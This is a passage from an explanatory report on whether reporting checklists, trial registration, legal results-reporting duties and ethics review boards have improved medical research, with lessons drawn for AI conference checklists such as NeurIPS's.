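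Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, divided the item on outcomes in the 2010 version of CONSORT into three parts. To pass, a paper had to define each outcome, explain how it was analysed and summarised, and state when it was measured, so scoring a paper took more than looking for a keyword.

Suppose a paper on a blood pressure drug gives its main outcome as "blood pressure after 12 weeks". The paper fails the item because readers can't tell whether the researchers used the upper or lower reading, or whether they compared final readings or changes since the start. It would pass if the researchers wrote "mean change in systolic blood pressure from enrolment to week 12" and were as precise about their other outcomes.

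ARRIVE needed even more interpretation. For *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019), Hair, Macleod and colleagues split ARRIVE's 20 items into 38 subitems and then into 108 questions. Two trained readers scored each paper separately, without knowing which trial group it was in, and a third settled their disagreements. The two readers agreed closely on whether the title named the species (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis, such as a single animal or a whole litter.

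### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, and trial reports in those journals are more complete. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarised a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared endorsing journals with others on 27 measures, most of them single CONSORT items. Endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and on five the difference was statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers had chosen.

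Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If a quarter of the trials in other journals did so, about 45% of those in endorsing journals would. That is a large difference, but more than half of the trials in endorsing journals would still lack an adequate description.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the difference may have other causes. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may also have more staff, stricter reviewers or authors who work with a statistician. Reporting was also improving over time, so a journal's reporting could have improved after endorsement anyway. Three of the five people who wrote the summary had led the development of CONSORT, but they acknowledged these problems. Hopewell and colleagues also concede in the 2025 statement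 that this evidence cannot prove endorsement caused the better reporting.

Some of the evidence on reporting guidelines comes from only a few journals. *Family medicine journals’ endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* (2024) describes an early comparison by Moher and colleagues, in which reporting improved more between 1994 and 1998 at three journals that adopted CONSORT (*BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) than at *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which did not. With only one comparison journal, any other change in that journal's editing during those years would distort the result. The evidence for other guidelines is weaker. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024) reports that a review of nine of them by Stevens and colleagues was inconclusive.

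Endorsement can also mean little in practice. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended the guideline to authors or required a completed checklist. They found too little information to tell which journals checked adherence. Of the 43 family medicine journals in the 2024 survey, only six required authors to follow CONSORT.

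Authors often ignore such recommendations. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* (2025) notes that all the leading kidney journals mention CONSORT in their instructions to authors. But of the trials it reviewed on this rare inflammation of the blood vessels, only three mentioned following the guideline, and only one came with a completed checklist.

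New instructions alone did little to improve reporting at the *Journal of Neurophysiology*. After an audit criticised the journal, its publisher added several required or strongly encouraged reporting practices in 2016 and 2018. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* (2023) reviewed 580 papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that several practices had stayed the same or got worse.

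### Giving authors a checklist or a template

Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested whether authors would report more if they had a checklist tailored to their kind of trial. CONSORT has extensions for particular designs, such as trials that randomise whole clinics, and combining several lists by hand is tedious. At 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist, editors sent authors a link to the tool when asking them to revise their paper. Half the authors received a combined checklist and a tool for drawing the participant diagram, and the other half only the diagram tool.

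Hopewell and colleagues randomised 324 manuscripts and analysed 197. The revised papers adequately reported 51% of the selected items in the checklist group and 47% in the other group, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). The trial was planned to detect a gain of 15 points. It was smaller than intended, but its result still makes a gain that large unlikely.

The WebCONSORT researchers had to exclude 127 manuscripts, mostly because they did not report randomised trials, although editorial staff were supposed to invite only authors reporting such trials. In nearly a quarter of the remaining papers, authors chose an extension that did not apply or missed one that did. Like the EMNLP 2025 authors who denied using datasets and then cited them, these authors gave a wrong answer to the question that determined which others they should answer. In *Taking advantage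 of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, Cobo and González (2016) argued that researchers should look for ways to improve the work of both editorial staff and authors.

Hopewell and colleagues suspected that the combined list was too long, lacked instructions and came too late. A different tool, COBWEB, had helped students write a trial report, but they used it in a supervised session and worked from a protocol the researchers had supplied.

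In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tried to reach authors who were still writing their papers. They gave 65 authors a document template that listed the reporting guideline's items under the usual headings of a paper. Another 65 received only general advice and a recommendation to use the right guideline.

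Only 37 of the 130 authors sent back a finished manuscript. Those with the template fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for the others, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from about −5 to 18 points, so the template may have helped usefully or not at all. The many dropouts could also have biased the comparison, because the authors who finished may have differed between the groups. It is therefore still unclear from this trial whether giving authors guidance earlier works.

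In the team's earlier pilot study, 20 authors completed a checklist just before submitting to a journal. Fifteen of them added nothing to their methods section. The other five added information, which raised the share of checklist items their papers reported from 63% to 74%.

### Requiring a checklist that nobody checks

Hair and colleagues ran the trial that most resembles what AI conferences do. *PLOS ONE* already encouraged authors to follow the ARRIVE guidelines. Between March and June 2015, it randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to its usual process or to one that also required an ARRIVE checklist. Staff emailed authors in the second group that they had to complete the checklist, with page numbers, before their paper could advance. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

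The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the usual process and 332 from the checklist group. None met every ARRIVE subitem. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems under the usual process and 39.5% with the checklist.

Only one of the 38 subitems improved significantly. The share of papers with full details of husbandry, such as lighting, temperature and food, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors can usually look up these facts and add them in a sentence, but they can't add a sample size calculation they never made. Ease can't be the whole explanation, though, because fewer than 3% of papers in either group gave full details of the animals' housing, which authors also know.

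The request may have had a small effect on other items too. The checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 subitems and worse on six, usually by a few percentage points. All these figures come from the same papers, so the 29 improvements are not independent of one another. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large gains because they thought only a large gain would justify the extra work for authors.

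*PLOS ONE* still processed papers whose authors did not return the checklist after a second request. But only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the group asked for a checklist lacked one, and excluding them did not change the pattern. The journal would therefore have gained little by rejecting papers without a checklist.

The requirement also took time. Papers in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the others, and waited 13 days instead of nine for an academic editor. These figures include some of the authors' time as well as the staff's, because the journal's records did not separate the two.

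### Reminding peer reviewers

A journal could instead ask its peer reviewers to look for omissions. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Reviewers in the intervention groups received an email explaining ten important and often neglected items, with instructions to check each one and ask the authors for anything missing.

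The first trial's analysis covered 243 published reports of randomised trials at seven journals. Articles whose reviewers had received the email adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% in the other articles. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 8.0. The second trial, at *BMJ Open*, covered 178 published protocols, which are plans for trials and have their own guideline, SPIRIT. The difference was 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 6.3.

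These scores also depend on the rule that an item counts only if a paper satisfies every part of it. When the researchers counted each part separately, the protocols in the intervention group scored 70% instead of 46%. The difference between the groups was negligible under both methods.

Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may be too busy for another task and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do. Some may have raised omissions that the authors didn't fix. The published articles can't show which happened. The email also arrived separately from the journal's normal instructions, so some reviewers may have missed it. But Jones and colleagues had a similar result when they gave reviewers each trial's registered main outcome. The published outcomes matched the registered ones no more often.

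### Telling authors exactly what is missing

Blanco and colleagues had someone read each manuscript and list its omissions for the authors. They worked with *BMJ Open*, which requires a CONSORT checklist for randomised trials, and included only manuscripts whose authors had supplied one. The manuscripts still adequately reported an average of about 4.6 of the eight core items the researchers examined.

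The trial had 24 manuscripts, 12 in each group. For the intervention group, a doctoral student who had studied reporting guidelines for two years used the authors' checklist to find the relevant passages and judged whether they were adequate. He then wrote specific requests, with examples of good wording. For instance, if a paper called its trial "double-blind", he might ask the authors to state who did not know which treatment each patient had received. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

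After revision, manuscripts in the intervention group adequately reported 1.43 more of the eight items than those in the control group, adjusted for their initial scores (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Nine papers in each group went back to their authors. In the intervention group, six of the nine ended with a perfect score and two others improved. In the control group, three improved slightly.

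The study's main weakness is its small size of 24 manuscripts. The journal rejected six of them after review, three from each group, so the researchers had to estimate how much those six would have improved. The effect disappears in the worst case, where the rejected papers in the intervention group stayed the same and those in the control group became perfect. That is very unlikely, since none of the control papers that improved became perfect. When the researchers left out the rejected papers, the gain was 1.75 items. A bigger limitation than the missing results is that one well-trained person did all the checking at one journal, and another checker might achieve less.

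An earlier trial by Cobo and colleagues, published in 2011, offers some support. An additional reviewer checked manuscripts against reporting guidelines, and the papers improved. Speich and colleagues call the improvement strong, while Blanco and colleagues call it slight and smaller than expected. The second description is probably safer, because Blanco's team included Cobo, who had led the trial. Blanco and colleagues also cite a study at a dental journal, without a randomised control group, in which reporting improved remarkably once editors checked adherence themselves.

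### Nature's compulsory checklist

In May 2013 the *Nature* journals began requiring authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising their papers. Editorial staff worked with authors to complete it, so the policy involved more than the single email at *PLOS ONE*. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change, and matches them with papers on similar topics from other publishers.

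The researchers focused on whether papers on animal experiments addressed four points: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. Blinding means that the people running the experiment or measuring its results don't know which animals received the treatment. None of 203 papers in the *Nature* journals covered all four points before the change, and 31 of 189 (16.4%) did afterwards. Among the matched papers, one of 164 did before the change and one of 189 did afterwards.

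Authors could satisfy the checklist by admitting that they had not taken a precaution, and most of the improvement came from such admissions.

| Precaution | Papers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Authors reported using it | 4% | 23% |
| Blinding | Remaining papers that still addressed it | 2% | 55% |
| Sample size calculation | Authors reported making one | 2% | 15% |
| Sample size calculation | Remaining papers that still addressed it | 2% | 58% |

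These admissions are useful because a reader who learns that nobody was blinded can treat the results with more caution, but they don't make the experiment any better. Some of the rise in reported blinding may reflect better experiments, but authors received the checklist at the revision stage, when they had usually finished their experiments. Many probably reported precautions that they would previously have left out.

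The study can't separate the effect of the form from that of the staff who promoted it. Reviewers may also have become stricter at the same time. The matched papers are an imperfect comparison because they came from 198 journals, many with fewer resources than *Nature*.

Two other studies found similar results. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (2017) compares *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no such checklist, and links the checklist to better reporting, except of the animals' sex. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* (2020) used software to score papers. *Nature*'s average score rose by nearly two points within a few years of the change. At another leading journal, *PNAS*, which had published calls for more rigour, the average rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

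### Whether checking does more than asking

The randomised trials measured different items, so their results are only roughly comparable. Blanco and colleagues measured their gain in items out of eight, and the table converts it into percentage points.

| Trial | What the authors or reviewers received | Papers analysed | Gain in reporting, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
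| Struthers and colleagues | Template for authors while writing | 37 | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Hopewell and colleagues (2016) | Tailored checklist for authors during revision | 197 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Hair and colleagues | Compulsory checklist, contents unchecked | 672 | About 3, between medians |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Reminder to reviewers | 243 | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminder to reviewers | 178 | 1 (−5 to 6) |
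| Blanco and colleagues | List of the paper's own omissions | 24 | 18 (4 to 32) |

The evidence that asking does little is fairly strong. It comes from several trials at dozens of journals, and all but the small template trial make a gain of more than about 10 points unlikely. Every estimate is slightly positive, so asking may improve reporting a little.

The evidence that specific checking does more than reminders is weaker. The gain in the *BMJ Open* trial was about 15 points larger than the gain from sending reminders to reviewers of trial reports, but the uncertainty range for that difference is roughly 0 to 30 points. The *Nature* results and the older trial by Cobo and colleagues make a real advantage more plausible. It is also unclear which part of the intervention mattered, because the student had expertise and time, his requests were precise, and they came with an editor's decision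 that the authors wanted to turn into an acceptance.

The student took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check only eight items, or about an hour for each additional item that authors reported adequately. Emailing ten items to a reviewer takes almost no effort and did not noticeably delay decisions. Despite the time checking takes, Speich and colleagues recommend that journals hire expert checkers, as *Trials* has done.

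### What carries over to AI conferences

The *PLOS ONE* trial suggests that conferences may not improve papers much by enforcing completion of a checklist if they rarely check the answers. NeurIPS is stricter about missing forms than *PLOS ONE* was, but most authors in the trial did return the form, and their papers hardly improved. AI conferences also expect ordinary reviewers to notice bad answers, but reviewers at medical journals achieved little even when they received an email explaining what to look for.

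Authors at AI conferences can read the questions in the paper template months before the deadline, and many have answered them in earlier years. Authors in the *PLOS ONE* trial received the request after submitting, so the trial can't show whether a familiar checklist influences how people plan their next study. Struthers and colleagues came closest to testing earlier guidance, but they too reached authors only at the writing stage, and most of their participants dropped out.

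Conferences would find it hard to copy what worked at *BMJ Open*. Checking the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would take about 7,700 hours at 87 minutes each. A journal can spread such work over the year and hold back one paper for another round of revision, but a conference handles all its papers on one timetable. NeurIPS would need about 48 people working full time to finish the checks in four weeks, or nearly 200 to check all 21,575 submissions.

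Checking only accepted papers, before their authors submit the final version, would make more sense. Authors would still have a reason to comply if publication depended on it, as it did for the eight papers NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021. A language model could read the papers first, and people could then confirm the omissions it finds, although none of the journal trials tested this.

This approach suits factual questions, including some about ethics, because a checker can notice a missing answer and the authors can supply it. The invented team with the Parkinson's model, for example, would know whether it had asked the speakers for consent.

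CONSORT's items on harm cover how researchers looked for harms and which ones occurred in each group. A trial team can count the patients who fell ill. But when AI researchers predict how their work might be misused, a checker has no record against which to judge the prediction.

The journal studies also suggest that conferences could improve their questions with a simple test before using them. Trained readers agreed on some items in the *Nature* checklist no more often than chance would predict, so the researchers who studied it recommended that developers measure agreement on each item in future. A conference could have two people answer every proposed question for the same 50 papers, then reword or drop any question on which they often disagree.

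## What happened when clinical trials had to be registered and reported

Reporting guidelines apply to papers about finished studies, but medicine also has two rules that apply earlier or carry a penalty. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* recounts that since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling participants if they want to publish it in a member journal. In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for the trials, to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Member journals can reject trials that break their rule, and sponsors who break the law can, in principle, be fined.

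### What registration fixes

Researchers who register a trial describe its design and name its primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. The registry dates the entry and keeps earlier versions, so anyone can see what the researchers planned before they had results.

Suppose researchers test a useless drug and measure ten unrelated outcomes. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can present the lucky one as what the trial was designed to test. If they have to name the main outcome in advance, the chance that it shows a benefit by luck is 2.5%.

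The journals' rule quickly led to more registrations. Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered studies in May 2005 and 22,714 that October, a rise of 73%. The editors had given researchers until September to register trials already under way, so many of the new entries were probably not commitments made before the trial began.

### Positive results before and after 2000

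Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

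Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration could explain the fall if earlier researchers had chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one, so without registration, almost half of the later teams might have been able to report a success by switching to that outcome. This doesn't show that the earlier teams switched outcomes.

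Registration and date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations. Researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), and unpublished failures would have made the later results look better. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running its trials. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

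A change in what the trials measured seems to explain little of the decline. Their list of trials shows that about half of the earlier ones measured an intermediate sign such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the later ones, and a drug can improve such a sign more easily than it can prevent deaths. But the decline is about as steep among trials that counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

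The dates are a more serious problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of the research teams must have registered partway through their trials. They may still have registered before seeing any results, since trial staff usually don't see them until late. But registration probably came too late to influence how they designed the trials.

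### Outcomes that changed after registration

Registration only prevents researchers from switching outcomes if someone compares the plan with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team checked each paper against the trial's detailed plan, called a protocol, if they could find one dated before the trial began, and otherwise against its registry entry. Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, so the team counted a change as correct if the paper declared it.

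In 58 trials (87%), the team found at least one undeclared discrepancy. Papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new. The 87% figure overstates the problem for the main results, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. In 13 trials (19%), the paper omitted a planned primary outcome.

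The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The two journals that rejected every letter had the best records on primary outcomes. Their trials were also the most likely to have a pre-trial protocol that outsiders could find (86% at the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 54% at *JAMA*). Authors may be more careful when readers can see their full plan, or the registry entries that the team mostly had to use for the other journals may have been too vague to compare fairly with the papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* did worse on secondary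 outcomes, reporting only 47% correctly.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, which requires authors to declare changes to outcomes, but several editors did not accept that they had to enforce that requirement. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison had taken Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planning outcomes in advance matters but "is not an altar at which to worship". *JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries "more of an issue for the individuals overseeing the trial registries".

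The editors were right that registry entries can be vague or outdated. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period. But that is a reason to correct the entries, because a plan constrains researchers only if other people can compare it with the paper.

The journals therefore treated registration much as NeurIPS treats its checklist. Editors enforced registration, as NeurIPS enforces completion, but often left others to check whether researchers had done what they promised. But registration gave Goldacre and colleagues a dated record of the original plans, which they used to expose the changes. Nobody could audit AI papers this way, because a checklist submitted with the paper doesn't show what the researchers originally intended.

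### A legal duty to post results

The US law requires sponsors to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial. The government can also withhold federal grants, according to the law firm McDermott in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

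Until a regulation took effect in 2017, it was unclear exactly which trials the law covered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of the trials and, on time or late, for 63.8%. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%.

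DeVito and colleagues found no record that the FDA had fined anyone or taken any other enforcement action under the regulation, and estimated that it could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. An FDA analyst told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance.

The law probably still had some effect, since sponsors posted many more results as the deadline approached. Sponsors without a legal duty to report posted far fewer. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about nine in ten of the universities' trials that were more than 13 months past completion had no results on the registry. The US law covered almost none of these trials. The comparison is rough, because British universities may have published their results elsewhere and drug companies have more staff for posting results.

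Sponsors complied fully when the FDA was also deciding whether to approve their drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 that came under them. Of the earlier trials, 29 had no positive result. Ten of those went unpublished, and journals published another seven with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the later trials had no positive result, and all six were published, one with a misleading interpretation. These sponsors had a strong reason to satisfy the FDA, and because their drugs had succeeded, they had less to hide than a company whose drug had failed.

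### Enforcement up to 2026

The FDA first sends the sponsor a pre-notice asking it to correct the problem. It can then send a formal notice of noncompliance, and fine the sponsor if it doesn't act within 30 days. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the FDA sent 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026 and eight formal notices from 2021 to April 2026. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists no fine for any of the eight.

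The FDA refused a petition for fines from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, citing its discretion, but agreed to make its pre-notices public (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). Then, on 30 March 2026, it emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. The FDA (2026) called this an extra chance to comply before it considered further action. In October it sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In November, 19 years after Congress passed the law, the campaign group TranspariMED still knew of no fine (*FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, 2026).

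In 2019, sponsors had posted no results for 36% of the trials whose results were due. In 2026, the FDA put that share at 29.6%, and an independent tracker cited by TranspariMED put it at 21.5%. Part of the improvement may reflect the passage of time, because no trial in the 2019 study could be more than about 20 months overdue, and sponsors have since had years to post late results. Neither 2026 figure measures how many sponsors met the deadline.

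TranspariMED blames the lack of enforcement partly on the law's wording, which requires officials to search each trial's files to decide whether the law applies. The group had suggested that the FDA send automated emails, which avoid that work. It expects the emails to produce hundreds of missing results, as similar reminders have in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania would prefer the agency to "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines.

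DeVito and colleagues argue that compliance will improve only when regulators routinely fine sponsors. That is plausible but untested, since there have been no fines. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, say missing results usually come from staff turnover, missed deadlines or confusion about who is responsible. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest, which fits this explanation. But fines could give an organisation a reason to put someone in charge of reporting.

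### Which AI requirements could become advance commitments

Authors who have published a dated plan must follow it or explain why they changed it, while authors who fill in a checklist at submission can word their answers to fit whatever happened. Authors could instead answer several of the questions that conferences now ask at submission in a public, dated plan.

| Subject | Commitment before the work | What an outsider could check later |
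|---|---|---|
| Experiments | The main test, how to score it and how many runs to report | Whether the paper reports that test in that way |
| Data | The source, and the consent or licence it must have | Which data the team used, and under what terms |
| Release | Who will have access to the model | Whether anyone else can download it |
| Code | The date when the code will be public | Whether the link works on that date |

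The invented Parkinson's team, for example, could have stated before collecting any recordings that it would use only recordings from people who had agreed to medical research. It would then have faced the consent problem while it could still choose other data. Predictions of harm are harder to turn into commitments, but the team could have promised an action, such as testing the model on speakers with different accents and withholding it if the error rates differed by more than a stated amount.

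Start dates are harder to verify in AI than in medicine. Enrolling a trial's first patient leaves records, but a machine learning team can run an experiment privately in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. Much AI research is also exploratory, and a plan for it might change every week. Organisers of a 2020 NeurIPS workshop asked authors to submit proposals for review before running their experiments, but the main conferences have not adopted this. Registering plans in advance would suit work with a visible start, such as a study with human participants or a new collection of personal data, and papers that claim to settle a question rather than explore one.

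A conference would also have to compare the plans with the papers. This would take one to seven hours per paper, or about 5,000 to 37,000 hours for all the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Language models could do a first comparison, and software could check release dates and access to models with almost no effort.

Promises that fall due after publication need a different penalty, because by then the authors have already been published. A conference could publicly list overdue code and refuse the authors' next submission until they release it. This penalty is mild enough to use every time, so it might work better than a severe one that organisers are reluctant to impose.

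Teams may not want competitors to see their plans, but a registry could keep entries sealed until the paper appears or a fixed period has passed. If it eventually opened the entries for unfinished projects too, researchers could ask those teams why they stopped. Researchers could then begin to count projects that someone changed or dropped because of a risk, which published papers almost never reveal.

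## Ethics review before research begins

Registering a trial commits researchers to a plan but doesn't require anyone to approve it. Most research on human subjects in the United States also needs advance approval from an institutional review board (IRB). Unlike a conference, an IRB can therefore demand changes before anyone collects data, and it can prevent a study from going ahead.

### How an institutional review board works

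Congress introduced the requirement in 1974, after a news agency exposed a government study of syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the case. From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the service did not offer it to the infected men until the study became public in 1972.

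Since 1991, US federal departments have shared one set of regulations for research on people, called the Common Rule. Researchers tell an ethics board what participants will do and read, what could go wrong, and how they will reduce the risks. According to Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research*, the board can approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board also checks that people will know enough about the study to consent to it.

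Studies of drugs and medical devices follow a separate version of the rules, published in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Unless the board uses a quicker "expedited" procedure, a majority of the members present at a meeting must approve the study, and at least one member present must have mainly non-scientific concerns. Boards usually approve a study or return it with comments, and rarely reject one outright. Researchers who later change their design must seek approval again. eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* lets a board halt a study that departs from the board's requirements.

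Suppose the hypothetical Parkinson's team had recruited patients and recorded them in a clinic. An ethics board could have required the team to tell patients that their voices would train a model, restrict who could hear the recordings, and let patients withdraw. The team would have had to make these changes to its conduct before recording anyone.

### What researchers have measured

In 2011, Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American IRBs. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that these studies covered who sits on boards, what boards cost, how they review research, and how their decisions vary. Even the studies of "outcomes" examined decisions, such as how much to pay participants or how to obtain consent, rather than whether participants were safer.

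A later review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), covered nearly 200 papers on ethics review. Of these, 53% examined committees' structures and procedures, 31% examined variation between committees, and 28% examined how long reviews took. Only 13% compared a committee's performance with existing standards or legislation, and a committee can meet a legal standard without protecting anyone.

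Some researchers have sent the same study to several review boards and found that the boards handled it differently. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a project to improve health care that needed approval at 14 sites. Twelve boards used the expedited procedure, and two discussed the project at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent from participants.

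Researchers at each site in that project took an average of 45 days to submit it for review, and the boards then took an average of 14 days to approve it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations delayed the submissions. The rules that the boards apply may therefore have caused most of the delay, even though it came before the boards saw the project.

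This kind of variation is awkward for researchers, but it doesn't show that any participant was harmed. In a low-risk study, either a signed form or a spoken explanation may protect people well enough. Since 2020, research conducted at several institutions and supported by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has had to use a single board. This prevents boards from contradicting one another about such a study, but it also makes their agreement harder to measure.

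GAO found that the two federal agencies overseeing ethics review boards check whether boards follow the regulations, but neither has assessed how well boards protect people. The agencies oversee about 2,300 boards, run by about 1,800 organisations. The Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year, so it would need at least 450 years to visit every organisation once. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

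The effectiveness of review boards is hard to assess because nobody has a validated measure of it, and boards are only one of several protections for participants. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, distinguishes between a board's administration, which managers can measure by, for example, the time to a decision, and the quality of its decisions. Conferences, like boards, are tempted to measure what is easy to count, such as completed checklists.

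In 2009, GAO investigators sent three independent ethics review boards a proposal to study a medical device that did not exist. One board approved it. After GAO's report, that board agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA regulation, and it later closed. Three boards are too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen, but the test shows that a board can approve a study without noticing a basic problem.

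HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to find ways to measure effectiveness. PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research ethics, reports that the department's advisory committee spent much of a meeting that March on the subject. There still appears to be no agreed measure.

### Paperwork or deterrence

In a 2010 article, the sociologists Carol Heimer and JuLeigh Petty described the American system as "bureaucratic ethics". They were concerned that following and documenting procedures had replaced behaving ethically. Critics make a similar charge of decoupling against conference checklists. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed an alternative at Stanford, warn that complex regulation can turn an IRB's work into "ethical window dressing".

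Studies of board members give some support to this view. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes a survey of the 28 non-scientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health. A large majority saw reviewing the consent documents as their main responsibility. They felt that colleagues listened to them, but in studies at academic health centres, members in similar positions felt ill prepared and not respected. A board that concentrates on the wording of a form could overlook a danger in the experiment. But participants learn about dangers from the consent form, so reading it closely isn't necessarily a distraction.

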